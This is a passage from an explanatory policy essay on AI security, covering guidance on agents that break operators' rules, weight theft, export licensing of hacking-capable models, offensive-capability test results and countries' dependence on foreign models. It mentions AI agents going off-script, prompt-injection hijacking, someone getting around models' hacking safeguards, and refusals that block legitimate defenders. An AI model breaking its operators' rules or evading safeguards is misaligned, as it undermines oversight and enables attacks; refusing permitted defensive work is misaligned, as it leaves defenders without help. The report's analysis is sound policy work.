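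Much of the rest is advice. In September the American agencies that warned about distillation urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence, and wanted allied countries included, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence", the term President Trump had ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices concern AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent hijacked by prompt injection doesn't count, because someone has instructed it. But several of the practices, such as strict limits on network connections and on ways to copy a model's weights, would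 also help against a foreign state.

Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in publishing advice on AI agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually, watching them closely and keeping people responsible for them. Britain has also paid for testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, its National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

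Guidance, standards and incident plans are mostly on the cost-effective list. Governments have made less progress on the expensive or politically difficult projects. The July talks with Chinese regulators about distillation, for example, produced no firm commitments.

### Secrecy and open research

AI developers have good reason to keep their training methods secret, but security research depends much more on publication. Brown and colleagues' work on compressing stolen weights gave thieves some useful ideas, but it also showed developers that limits on outgoing data may delay theft for less time than they expected.

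Security researchers often handle this conflict by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once there is a fix. This method works less well for encryption, which organisations take years to replace. Spies already collect encrypted messages hoping to read them later, and CBS News points out that someone could steal an AI company's code-breaking discoveries. The method doesn't apply to training secrets, because there is nothing for anyone else to fix.

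Secrecy tends to fail eventually. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Researchers published the ideas anyway, programmers gave away the software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up, as *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts. AI companies may still find a delay worthwhile, because their leads are short. The case for hiding advice on defence is weaker. The American law lets the NSA classify its guidance and choose who receives it, which could exclude small companies and outside researchers who might find mistakes in it.

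### State help and state control

A government that helps to protect an AI company can also gain power over it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

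The department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff two weeks later, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The department had published no criteria for the decision. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other developers have since agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

Developers might reasonably worry about accepting security help from the same government, and their foreign customers have even more reason to worry. An intelligence agency that tests a company's defences learns how to get in, and one of the NSA's main jobs is getting into other people's systems.

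But a private company can't defend itself alone against the best foreign intelligence services. It makes sense to separate the kinds of government involvement as far as possible, since a government can warn a company about hackers or test its defences without deciding who may buy its product. *AI Security Priorities* suggests independent audits, perhaps through a joint board, to stop either the government or the company from dominating. The proposal would be more convincing if the government also published its reasons for restricting a model and gave notice, except in an emergency.

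### Safeguards that also stop defenders

A security engineer may ask a model to write an attack that uses a flaw, to find out whether the flaw is dangerous. A spy may ask for the same attack, and refusing both of them doesn't protect anyone from a spy who has another model.

Defenders can gain a lot from capable AI. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.

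In July 2026 technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a public statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open-weight models meet this need. The leading closed developers did not sign. That week OpenAI and Anthropic were making a different case in Washington, about Chinese open models. All these companies had products to protect, so their positions don't count for much without evidence.

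British and American government testers gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, an attack with 32 steps. Kimi completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi never managed to run arbitrary code, but the best closed models did so for about 20 of them. The closed models seemed considerably better at hacking, but the testers had switched off these models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. For some defensive work, an engineer may therefore get more from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses to help.

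One compromise is to give fuller access to people whose work requires it, such as national cybersecurity agencies, power grid operators and specialists who respond to break-ins. Criminals already steal ordinary AI accounts in large numbers, and these accounts would be more valuable, so developers would need to check more than a password. Small organisations with old systems and no security staff would be unlikely to qualify, though attackers find them easiest to rob. They would depend on somebody else to use the better model for them.

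### Countries that depend on foreign models

The American directive in June also cut off allied governments and companies without notice. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

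Few countries can solve this by building their own frontier models. A training run for a large frontier model may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the next model will probably cost more. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even the richest buyers usually need American chips, and the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

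Running somebody else's model is much cheaper. In the study, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey estimate that a country could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practise switching to it. A hospital that has never practised switching may discover during an emergency that its software works with only one company's model.

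A reserve model will often be weaker than the attackers' best models, so dependent countries also have reason to bargain for continued access. They could ask for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such promises may not be enough, though. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others its GPS signal.

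Woodward and Rogoyski also warn poorer countries against neglecting ordinary security, because AI-run attacks have mostly exploited basic weaknesses. A country with little money will almost certainly get more protection from fixing those weaknesses in its hospitals and power stations than from training its own model.
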